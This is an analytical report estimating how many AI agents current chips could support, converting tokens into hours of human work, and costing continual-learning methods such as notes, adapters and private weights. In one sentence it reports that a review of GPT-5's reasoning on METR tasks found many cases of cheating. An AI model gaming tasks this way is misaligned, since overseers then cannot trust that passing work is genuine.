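Serving answers 2.2 times as fast therefore costs the operator about twelve times as much per token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a similar pattern in another setup, where raising the answer speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 to 200.

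At the extreme, the program TileRT gives one user all eight chips of a B200 server. With the open model GLM-5 and 8,000 tokens of input, it produced 340 tokens a second, enough for a 300-word page in little more than a second. That is nearly twice the fastest conventional result, but the server's memory is fast enough to allow about 3,000 tokens a second for this model. The shortfall comes mostly from small delays. An ordinary program splits the work for each token into many separate steps, and the chips lose a little time starting and finishing each one. TileRT avoids much of this delay by running as a single continuous program.

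For a population of agents, large batches get the most work out of a given number of chips. A few very fast agents are better when each step of a job depends on the one before, because a thousand slow agents can't finish such a job sooner than one slow agent.

### Larger models and other chips

More capable models than Kimi K2.6 already existed when the estimate came out. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, Kimi K2.6 scored 8 points below GPT-5.5 and about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for each token of GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot sold close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run, and the racks would produce about a quarter as many of its tokens.

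Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and doesn't fit on a single server of eight B200s. Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, whose sizes Anthropic has not published. But a model with nearly three times as many weights need not cost three times as much to run on long texts. According to SemiAnalysis, most of K3's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it. Operators still have to save copies of the summary at intervals so that agents can resume from them, which uses up some of the memory saved.

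The racks also have about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Multiplying their output by 2.5 would give the world total only if other chips produced as many tokens for the same rated speed, and many produce fewer. In the AgentPerf test where each GB300 ran 57.5 agents, an H200 ran 1.4. Per H100-equivalent, the GB300 ran about 16 times as many agents as the H200.

Much of the difference arises because a rack joins 72 chips, so each chip needs to hold only a small part of the model. This leaves more memory for caches and allows larger batches. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists about 61,000 agents per megawatt for GB300 racks, 21,000 for B300 chips outside them and 2,600 for H200s. These figures count only the power used by the chips and their memory, so a whole data centre would run fewer agents per megawatt.

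The gap is probably smaller than in this test. Nvidia tuned the software for its GB300s, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself and warns that the H200s may have more room to improve. In the SemiAnalysis ranking for short chats, B200 and B300 chips outside racks handled about three quarters as many tokens as the GB200s.

If the remaining 60% of computing power performed as poorly as the H200s, it would add only about a tenth to the racks' total. The total for all chips is therefore probably between 1.1 and 2.5 times the racks' total. Google's TPUs make up much of the remainder and also work in large connected groups, which suggests that the lowest end of that range is too pessimistic.

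### Is there enough capacity for today's users?

Human-level agents would have to compete for chips with the people and companies that already use them. Epoch AI puts demand in spring 2026 at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, based on how heavily software engineers use AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. About 30 million people worldwide work as software engineers, and in one survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If 47% of those engineers used as much AI as Meta's staff, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, or about 4 billion if they each used as much as Apple's limit allows.

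Actual traffic is consistent with the lower end of that range. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated 5 billion for all providers. Both figures probably consist mostly of input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be generating about 130 million output tokens a second, and all providers together about 560 million.

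The racks could easily meet that demand with short inputs, but not if every request had 128,000 tokens. Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Traffic at Google and worldwide has been rising about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects the chips' capacity for a given model to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, demand of 4 billion tokens a second would overtake a supply of 6 billion, the figure for 25,000-token inputs, in less than five months. Demand of 200 million would take a little over three years.

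The comparison is loose because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce these tokens. Traffic could grow tenfold without requiring ten times the hardware if users moved to smaller models, which have been improving quickly. Higher prices would also reduce demand. By May 2026, Anthropic had already cut some users' quotas at busy hours and offered incentives to work at other times.

Later evidence mostly suggests a shortage, though none of it measures worldwide demand. In August, Quilici and colleagues wrote that long agent sessions had become the main work of chips that serve customers. If they are right, the long-context figures now matter most, and those show the least spare capacity. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the model's speed fell from 30 tokens a second to 13 and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Kilo's *Why we won’t see another DeepSeek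 moment anytime soon*. This is weak evidence about the industry, because Kilo sells coding software and describes only one company in the weeks after a popular launch.

Software changes are also increasing supply without adding chips. Quilici and colleagues describe dozens made within a few months, several of which raised output on the same chips by 20% or more. One change more than doubled the output of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

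New hardware should help as well. Nvidia claims that its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, handles up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack when each user gets 160 tokens per second. That is a best case, because current racks can only reach that speed by running small, inefficient batches. The gain should be much smaller for operators running many agents at ordinary speeds.

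## How many tokens equal an hour of human work?

An agent probably has to produce between 8 and 280 tokens a second to keep pace with a person. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) calculated the low figure from how fast people think and the high figure from how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 used on tasks that people had also done. Dividing the supply of tokens by the rate per agent gives the number of agents.

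### Thinking speed or finished tasks

Counting only the words an employee writes or speaks would miss most of the work, because people think far more than they say. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, therefore assumes a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. For an eight-hour day:

380 words a minute × 480 minutes ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 240,000 tokens

That is about 8 tokens a second. Other writers' figures are slightly higher. Cannell's was about 10 tokens a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second.

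All three figures are based on the assumption that a word of human thought is equal to a word from a model. Epoch AI doubts that this is generally true. Compared with estimates based on human thinking time, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens but seems to need many more for software work.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had people and AI models attempt the same software tasks, such as debugging a program. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, the equivalent of 250 to 2,500 pages of text. That is 28 to 278 tokens per second of the person's time, or 800,000 to 8 million per working day. At $10 per million tokens, those tokens cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour.

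The task-based figure is the better guide because it compares finished work. A figure based on thinking speed counts the words that pass through a person's mind, which may be very different from the number a model needs to reach the same result.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses price instead of tokens to convert human work into hardware. METR's earlier results suggested that about $80 of model use matched 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost about twice that, so half an H100 would match one person. But at the $1.95 an hour Anthropic paid for its computing in 2024, $6 would rent about three H100s. Some of the $6 is also the AI company's profit, which would lower the number of H100s per person.

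### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI applied its two conversions to OpenAI's chips. It believed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips in 2025 and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. At their full rated speed, these could do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that real inference reaches 5% to 30% of that speed, which leaves about 10^25 operations a day.

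OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but Epoch AI guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, which means 100 to 600 billion operations. On that basis, OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so by September the number was probably around 4 billion. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software, which brought the total to 20 trillion, within the range estimated from the chips. Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 19 trillion.

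| Conversion | Tokens per working day | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, light use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, heavy use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's final median estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median corresponds to 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day, or 94 a second. This is close to the middle of the task-based range, so thinking speed seems to affect mainly the top of the interval.

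This estimate assumes that a digital worker works eight hours a day. Chips can run day and night, so one agent running continuously can do the work of three such workers. The 7 million workers are therefore equivalent to about 2.3 million agents running at the same time, which is the number to compare with other estimates of an AI population.

Epoch AI divides OpenAI's computing power by 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and gets about 100,000 workers. It says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its published numbers give a ratio of only 60 to 70. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, and the summary of the article that Denain and colleagues published gives "tens of millions", so the 500 is probably left over from an earlier version. Even 60 is too high for a fair comparison, because the 100,000 brains would think around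 the clock. The number of simultaneous agents, 2.3 million, is only about 20 times larger.

### Tokens that the agent reads

Epoch AI does not specify whether its task figures include the tokens GPT-5 read. It prices all the tokens at the output rate, which suggests that it counted only output. Counting input as well would make a large difference for agents. caseymilkweed quotes METR's figures for an earlier test on AI research problems, in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an average eight-hour run. They read about 1,000 tokens a second and wrote about 17.

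Most of that reading is repetition. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens agents use are text the model has already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-centre consultancy found that 96% of the input to its own coding agents was old conversation being reread. The KV cache avoids nearly all the arithmetic for this repeated text.

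Processing a new input token takes about as much arithmetic as generating an output token. If METR's agents had reused text at these rates, they would have processed a total of three to nine new input and output tokens for each token they wrote. The figure of 7 million workers for OpenAI would then fall to between about 800,000 and 2 million, unless Epoch AI's low utilisation figures already account for processing input. Both results are within Epoch AI's interval.

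The estimate of the world's token supply avoids this problem because Epoch AI subtracted the work of reading the input before counting the output.

### From the world's tokens to a number of agents

The table applies both conversions to the 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could produce.

| Input per request | At 8.3 tokens per second (thinking speed) | At 28 (light task use) | At 278 (heavy task use) |
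|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.4 billion | 720 million | 72 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 720 million | 220 million | 22 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 60 million | 18 million | 1.8 million |

The largest number is more than a thousand times the smallest, even though the chips and model are the same. Input length accounts for a factor of 40, and the conversion from tokens to hours of human work accounts for a factor of 33.

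Agentic work belongs near the bottom of the table. The typical request in SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions had 142,000 tokens of input. For its newer index of chip performance, Epoch AI assumes 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones per request, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The top row is closer to a chatbot answering a question, and answering many separate questions isn't equivalent to a day's work on a project.

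The bottom row is too low because it leaves out the computation saved by caching text. With caching, the racks might produce about 1.7 billion tokens a second at 142,000 tokens of input, enough for about 6 million agents with heavy token use or 61 million with light use. These two agent counts fit long agentic tasks better than the other figures here.

An agent that uses many tokens would also be slower than a person. The supply figures assume that each request receives 35 tokens a second. At that rate, an hour of human work would take the agent 48 minutes if it needs 100,000 tokens, but almost eight hours if it needs a million. The agent could catch up by splitting the task into eight parallel streams, if the task can be divided that way, or the operator could run smaller batches to speed up each request and accept a lower total output. The 6 million figure therefore measures how much work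 the racks could do, and the number of agents that could keep up with people would probably be smaller.

Epoch AI has since tried counting agents without converting thoughts or tasks into tokens. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model and counts each hour it runs as an hour of human work. Such an agent works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time employees.

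At an ordinary speed of 30 tokens a second, an agent takes about 15 seconds to write a typical answer of 444 tokens and then waits about 4 seconds for a tool, so it averages roughly 24 tokens a second. Treating an hour of this as an hour of human work therefore assumes that the model uses tokens about as sparingly as GPT-5 did on METR's easiest cases. Li and Bye acknowledge that they compare only working hours, and that agents can work much faster than people but with varying quality.

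### How long a task can be

The conversion is meaningful only for tasks that the model can finish. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. Hour-long software tasks were therefore well within GPT-5's range, and Epoch AI's figures for such tasks are reasonable.

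In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. This lets us convert tokens into human work for tasks of up to roughly two days, but only software tasks with a clear goal and results that can be checked automatically. We can't do the same for a month of managing a team or a year of research, because no model has a measured success rate on such work.

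Token use per hour may also rise as tasks get longer, because the agent's record grows and it may start more helpers. The two METR results suggest the opposite, but they aren't directly comparable because they count hours differently. GPT-5 needed at least 100,000 tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, however long GPT-5 itself took. The agents on research problems wrote about 62,000 tokens per hour of their own time, in which they may have achieved more or less than a person would in an hour.

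Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Part of that drop probably comes from lower token prices rather than from models using fewer tokens, but a conversion that Epoch AI measured with GPT-5 will still overstate how many tokens newer models need for the same tasks a year later. It may still be about right for the harder tasks people have since begun giving to AI.

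### The price of failure

Half of all attempts at the limit of a model's time horizon fail, and the failed ones use tokens too. If an operator can recognise a failure at no cost and simply try again, the average cost is:

tokens per finished task = tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

If an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its chance of success halves for every 16 hours the task would take a person.

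| Task length for a person | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 1.04 |
| 8 hours | 71% | 1.4 |
| 40 hours | 18% | 5.7 |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 1,024 |

On these assumptions, failures add few tokens to a day's work but make a month's work in one attempt take impractically many. If someone checked the agent every eight hours and had it redo only the last stretch when it failed, the whole month could take about 1.4 times as many tokens as a flawless agent would use, not counting the checks. Retrying doesn't fix every real failure, though, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same point every time.

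The effort needed to check work depends on the kind of work. A program with pass-or-fail tests takes little effort to check, though passing doesn't always prove the work is good. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. A research plan has no such test, so a person or another agent has to read it.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as people's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of requirements that the work met, so it can't be used as the chance of success in the formula above. An employer would still have to find out which requirements the work didn't meet, which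 takes up some of the time the agent saved.

METR's cost figures leave out failed runs. According to caseymilkweed, more than 80% of successful runs in METR's study cost less than 10% of what an engineer on $143.61 an hour would have earned for the same task. If every success came with one failure, the cost per success would double, and AI would still be far cheaper than the engineer. The doubling matters more for a population estimate, because it would halve the number of human workers that the same chips could match.

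### What people actually use

Workplace use provides a rough check on these conversions. Meta's employees each used about 23.5 million tokens per day, and Epoch AI assumes about 1 million of these were output. The thinking-speed conversion implies that the AI would be doing the work of four additional people per employee, while the median of Epoch AI's digital-worker estimate implies a little over a third of one person's work, which is much easier to believe.

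But the 1 million depends on Epoch AI's assumption of 25 input tokens per output token. If Meta's traffic looked like SemiAnalysis's typical agent request, which has 320 input tokens per output token, the same 23.5 million tokens would include only about 73,000 output tokens, less than a third of a working day at thinking speed. The check is therefore evidence against the most generous conversion only if Epoch AI's ratio is roughly right.

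Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. That would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of the accompanying input. This is equivalent to nearly two digital workers at Epoch AI's median, or 21 at thinking speed. Most engineers may spend far less than the limit.

OpenAI reports agent use in hours instead. According to its *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users among its staff regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once. If an hour of agent work equals an hour of human work, each of these people had the equivalent of seven or eight full-time assistants.

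Their output probably didn't grow that much. OpenAI, describing how its researchers use agents, expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks and people still decide which results are worth pursuing. Ordinary use is even further from independent work. According to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), the AI spends most of the time waiting for a person's next command. A real digital employee would take a rough request and work on it until it was done, asking for help when stuck.

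## What does continuous learning add to the cost of an agent?

Continuous learning could add almost nothing to the hardware an agent needs, or it could cut the number of agents that fit on existing chips by a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the difference comes from where the agent stores what it learns. Thousands of agents can share one copy of a model's weights as long as the weights don't change. An agent that learns by writing notes can keep using the shared copy, but one that learns by changing weights needs at least some weights of its own.

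The table shows how many agents would fit in the 800,000 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, using a model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.6.

| How the agent learns | What it stores for itself | Memory per agent | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and long context | KV cache for 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 170 million |
| Personal adapter | 10 billion extra weights, 2 bytes each | 20 GB | 39 million |
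| Private weights | 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 1.6 million |
| Private weights, always ready to train | 1 trillion weights, 16 bytes each | 16,000 GB | 50,000 |

For agents that share weights, the table sets aside half a terabyte of memory in each of the 48,000 racks for the shared copy. Each row counts only the memory listed in it. An agent with an adapter would also need a cache for its text, which would lower the number of these agents from 39 million to about 32 million. Counting the whole reference stock would roughly double the table's numbers.

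The racks can generate enough tokens for roughly 6 million to 61 million agents that work with long texts. If agents learned only through notes, the chips would reach their limit on token generation long before they ran out of memory. If each agent had its own private weights, memory would usually run out first.

### Notes and long context

The way for an agent to learn that uses the fewest computing resources is to keep a file of what it has found out and read it before each task. The model itself doesn't change. The file takes up very little disk space, but once the agent reads it, the KV cache needs about 35 kilobytes for each token.

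An agent writing 28 tokens a second fills a 128,000-token context in about 76 minutes, so it can't keep all its work there. In a working year of 2,000 hours it would write about 200 million tokens, and a cache for all of them would take up 7 terabytes, 14 times as much as the model. To fit the year into 128,000 tokens, the agent would have to condense every 1,600 tokens of its work into one. Notes take few resources largely because the agent discards, or leaves on disk, nearly everything that happened.

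The notes last as long as the file does, but the model may not be able to use them well. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a test in which small models read material about Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, and then translated phrases into English. With their weights frozen, the models could use the material when they read about only one language, but after they read about both in turn, their scores fell so far that they were relying almost entirely on what they knew before the test.

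This is a little like the experiment Byrnes proposes, but with a language instead of linear algebra. Translating phrases is easier because the model doesn't have to build each idea on the one before, so the test provides little evidence about his claim that a frozen model could never learn a whole new subject.

Text also becomes harder to use as it gets longer. In another test in *Nested Learning*, a small language model of the standard design had to find a long identification code hidden in other text. It succeeded 78% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 41% with 16,000. These percentages don't apply to commercial models, which can handle far longer texts. But an agent that depends on its notes will have a similar problem as they grow.

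### A personal adapter

An adapter stores lessons in a small set of extra weights. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one part of a model is a table of 7,000 by 7,000 weights, or 49 million numbers. LoRA keeps this table fixed and trains two narrow ones, perhaps 7,000 by 32 and 32 by 7,000. Multiplying them produces a full-sized table of corrections to add to the original. The two narrow tables contain 448,000 numbers, about 1% of the original, which is the proportion assumed for the 20-gigabyte adapter above.

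Agents with different adapters can still share the large tables of weights. The chips apply the shared weights to all the agents' tokens together, then apply each adapter to its own agent's tokens. Kimi K2.6 uses about 3% of its weights for each token. If the adapter is spread evenly across the model, the chips need to read only about 0.6 gigabytes of it per token, much less than the 4.5 gigabytes of cache they have to read anyway.

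*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model teach itself. SEAL gives a passage to a model with 7 billion weights. The model writes down what follows from the passage, and SEAL trains a LoRA adapter on these notes. The researchers then take the passage away and ask the model questions about it.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
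|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after practice at writing them | 47.0% |

Training on the passage itself hardly helped, so an agent that simply trained on its own records might learn very little. Training the model to write better notes helped much more. The model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the system trained an adapter on each set to see which led to the best answers. The system then trained the model to write notes like the best ones and repeated the process with another batch of passages.

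Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 trials would take about four to six hours if they ran one after another. A developer would need to run this practice only once, because all the agents could use the improved model. Each new lesson would then take one set of notes and one short training run.

Even with the best adapter, the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could fully understand them when the text was in its context. Notes therefore work better than an adapter as long as the text fits in the context. An adapter becomes more useful when an agent has to remember more than it can keep there.

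SEAL did better at learning visual puzzles. A model with a billion weights solved none of eight puzzles from a few examples alone. When it chose its own training settings, 20% of its attempts led to the right answer, rising to 72.5% after practice. But the researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could learn, and the model solved all of them with settings designed by people.

SEAL's answers about earlier passages also got gradually worse as it learned new ones, though they never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that tests how much each change makes the model forget, then rejects or scales down any change that makes it forget too much. This protects old knowledge, but the agent may miss some new lessons.

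Training an adapter also takes more memory than using one. Training needs 16 bytes per adapter weight, so a 10-billion-weight adapter takes up 160 gigabytes. If every agent kept its adapter ready to train at all times, the racks could hold about 5 million agents instead of 39 million.

### Changing the model's own weights

Training all of a model's weights gives it the most room for new knowledge, but can also make it forget the most. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts in sequence, then used a separate set of general questions to test how much it had forgotten. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after training all the weights and by 71% after training a LoRA adapter. With sparse memory finetuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the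 new facts.

The method replaces part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To learn a new fact, the program changes just 500 slots, chosen from those that processing the fact uses much more often than processing ordinary text does. It leaves alone the slots used for all kinds of text, because they probably help with general skills such as grammar.

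Each slot has 1,024 numbers, so one fact changes at most 512,000 numbers, or about a megabyte at two bytes each. An agent could in principle store only its changed slots and share the rest of the model with other agents. Twenty gigabytes, the size of the adapter in the first table, would then hold the changes from about 20,000 facts, or more if different facts changed some of the same slots.

The model in this experiment had memory slots from the start, which most models don't. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that researchers can add these slots to a model someone else has already trained. The modified model still learned quickly and forgot little. When researchers trained all the weights instead, the same kind of model learned less and became much worse at mathematical word problems.

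*Nested Learning* introduces a system called Hope, which updates some layers often and others rarely. The fast layers pick up new material quickly, while the slow ones keep it for longer. In the translation test, a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned both Manchu and Kalamang and translated almost as well as an ordinary model that had read about only one of them. Hope also beat older methods at learning new categories of text, such as 77 kinds of questions from bank customers.

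Hope needs little extra arithmetic because it changes only the layers due for an update at any moment. Updating the slowest layers about every 2,000 tokens, or five pages, worked nearly as well as updating them every 500 and was much faster. Memory is a bigger problem for a large population. Hope updates the kind of layers that hold most of a typical model's weights, so an agent with its own version of all of them would need nearly as much memory as one with completely private weights.

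Private weights also prevent batching, since each copy serves only one agent. A GB200 rack could hold 26 private copies of Kimi K2.6. If memory efficiency and delay match the values Epoch AI fitted to benchmark results, each agent would produce about 135 tokens a second, and the whole rack about 3,500. With shared weights and short inputs, the same rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second.

There would be few private agents, but each could write tokens nearly five times as fast as a light user needs to keep up with a person. A heavy user would need twice the speed these agents could reach. All the racks together would produce about 190 million tokens a second, roughly a ninth of what they could with shared weights and long texts.

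### Learning in shifts, and smaller models

An agent whose weights are always ready to train needs 32 times as much memory as one that only uses them. A common training method stores each weight in two bytes, a more precise copy in four, the latest suggested change in two, and running averages of past changes in eight. That makes 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for an agent that doesn't train. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, which is more than a GB200 rack can hold.

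Agents may not need the running averages, and without them the racks could hold about 100,000 agents ready to train instead of 50,000. Lin and colleagues found that a simpler method without running averages caused less forgetting when they trained memory slots, although it didn't help when they trained all the weights or an adapter. *Nested Learning* warns that the averages record how the model has been learning, and that discarding them can make it worse at learning new abilities.

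Learning in shifts would save far more memory. An agent could work from its compact weights for most of the day and load the extra data needed for training only when it has something to learn. The rest of the time, that data could stay on ordinary disks.

| Time each agent spends training per day | Average memory per agent | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 16 TB | 50,000 |
| 8 hours | 5.7 TB | 140,000 |
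| 1 hour | 1.1 TB | 700,000 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 TB | 1.3 million |

These figures exclude the time needed to move data between disks and chips. They are also based on the assumption that agents take turns training, so that only a few train at any moment.

Smaller models would raise the limits further. With 100 billion weights instead of a trillion, the racks could hold 16 million agents with private weights, or 500,000 that were always ready to train. A smaller model has less room for new knowledge, but Epoch AI expects smaller models to catch up quickly with the abilities of today's best ones. If they do, the same racks will be able to hold many more agents of any given ability with private weights.

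### Keeping old skills

How much a model forgets depends partly on which answers it is trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce an expert's answer word for word, even if the model would never have produced that wording itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on its own answers.

In this method, the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is also given an expert's example, and calculates its own probability for each token in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns from the example without having to copy its wording.

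The teacher, a model with 7 billion weights that was given the relevant example, got 100% right on a task that involved choosing the right software tool for a request. The same model got 42% right without the example. By a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the teacher was only about half as far from the original model as an ordinarily fine-tuned model was.

They then taught one model to answer science questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, one skill after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once it began learning the next. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model that practised programming kept more of its general abilities, for the amount it learned, than a model trained with GRPO, a widely used method that rewards successful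 answers.

A person learns far more than three skills in a career. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) questions whether the method remains reliable when training continues across many subjects. The method also requires good examples, which an agent may not have when it faces a problem that nobody at its company has solved.

### The arithmetic of learning

Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, and training takes about six. Two of the six run the model as usual. The other four trace the model's error back through its layers and work out how to change each weight. Training an adapter takes about four, because the large shared weights don't change.

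An agent that learned once from every token would need two operations to work and six to train, four times as many as an agent that only worked. If the training program could reuse the calculation that the agent did while working, the total would be six operations, or three times as many. In the first case:

arithmetic compared with an agent that doesn't learn = 1 + 3 × share of tokens it learns from × number of passes

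The amount of arithmetic depends heavily on the number of passes, because current methods rarely learn anything from a single reading. Lin and colleagues trained on 64 rewordings of each trivia fact, each padded to 64 tokens, so a fact of about 20 tokens took as much arithmetic as about 200 passes over it. Self-distillation needs more arithmetic per pass, about ten operations per weight for each token, because the student has to write an answer and the teacher has to read it.

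| Share of tokens the agent learns from | Passes | Arithmetic compared with no learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 4 times |
| All | 200 | 601 times |
| 1% | 200 | 7 times |
| 0.1% | 200 | 1.6 times |

Most of what a person reads and says in a working day teaches them nothing new, and the same is probably true of an agent that rereads the same files. An agent that learned only from the tokens that taught it something new could therefore learn with little extra compute, but recognising those tokens is hard.

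Quadrupling the arithmetic would cut the number of agents to nearly a quarter when texts are short, because arithmetic is then the bottleneck. With long texts, the number could fall less, because the chips are often idle while they wait for data from memory, and training could use some of that time.

### One model that learns from every agent

If a developer trained one shared model on every agent's experience, the agents would need no private weights, and the memory limit would stay at 170 million agents. The developer would need only one set of training data in memory, 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, however many agents there were.

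Suppose 10 million agents each write 28 tokens a second. Together they would write about 24 trillion tokens a day, roughly as much text as developers use to train a large model from scratch. For a model that uses 32 billion weights per token:

24 trillion tokens × 6 × 32 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The reference stock could do this in about two and a half minutes at full specified speed, or eight minutes at 30% of that speed, which is less than 1% of the day. These estimates leave out the extra arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another in long texts. Two hundred passes over everything would take more than a day, so the developer would still have to select the most useful material.

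New weights would also make the agents' KV caches out of date, since the old weights produced them. Each agent would have to reread its text or keep using a cache that doesn't match the new weights. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a rack can read about ten texts of 128,000 tokens each second. A rack with 1,000 agents would therefore spend about 100 seconds rereading after each update, which would take up a small share of its time if updates came once a day and a very large share if they came every few minutes.

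Pooling should also reduce forgetting. According to Lin and colleagues, lessons interfere with one another when a model learns them in sequence, and mixing in old material helps. They consider this wasteful because the amount to repeat keeps growing, but with pooled learning the repetition would be shared among all the agents. SEAL provides some evidence that a model can learn many lessons at once. After one training run on notes about 200 passages, the model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% when it learned each passage separately.

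The main drawback is that the agents all learn the same things. An agent at a law firm has to know about the firm's clients, and the firm won't want that knowledge in a model that its competitors also use. The agent also couldn't learn from a mistake until the next update. Notes or a small adapter could solve both problems, while the shared model learns only lessons that are useful to everyone. This combination looks like the most practical way to run a large population of learning agents, if the developer can filter out mistaken conclusions before training on them. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long.

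### If learning were part of running

A brain learns while it works, and it uses roughly the same amount of energy whether or not the person learns anything that day. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain already allows for learning. An AI that worked the same way would need no separate training runs while in use, so learning would add almost nothing to the computation it needs.

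This is also why, in Byrnes's example, raising an engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he quotes a much higher ratio for AI, "several hundred million", from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

Training one of today's models on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly as much arithmetic as running it for 220,000 working years, if it writes 200 million tokens per working year. A million copies would do that much work in under three months. Training from scratch therefore adds little to the arithmetic needed for each agent in a large population, because all the copies share one training run.

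The gap matters more for what an agent can learn on its own. Language models need so much text partly because they learn little from each example, and one agent may not gather enough experience in a month to master a new job. Pooling experience would help with tasks that thousands of agents share, but not with a task that only one agent does.

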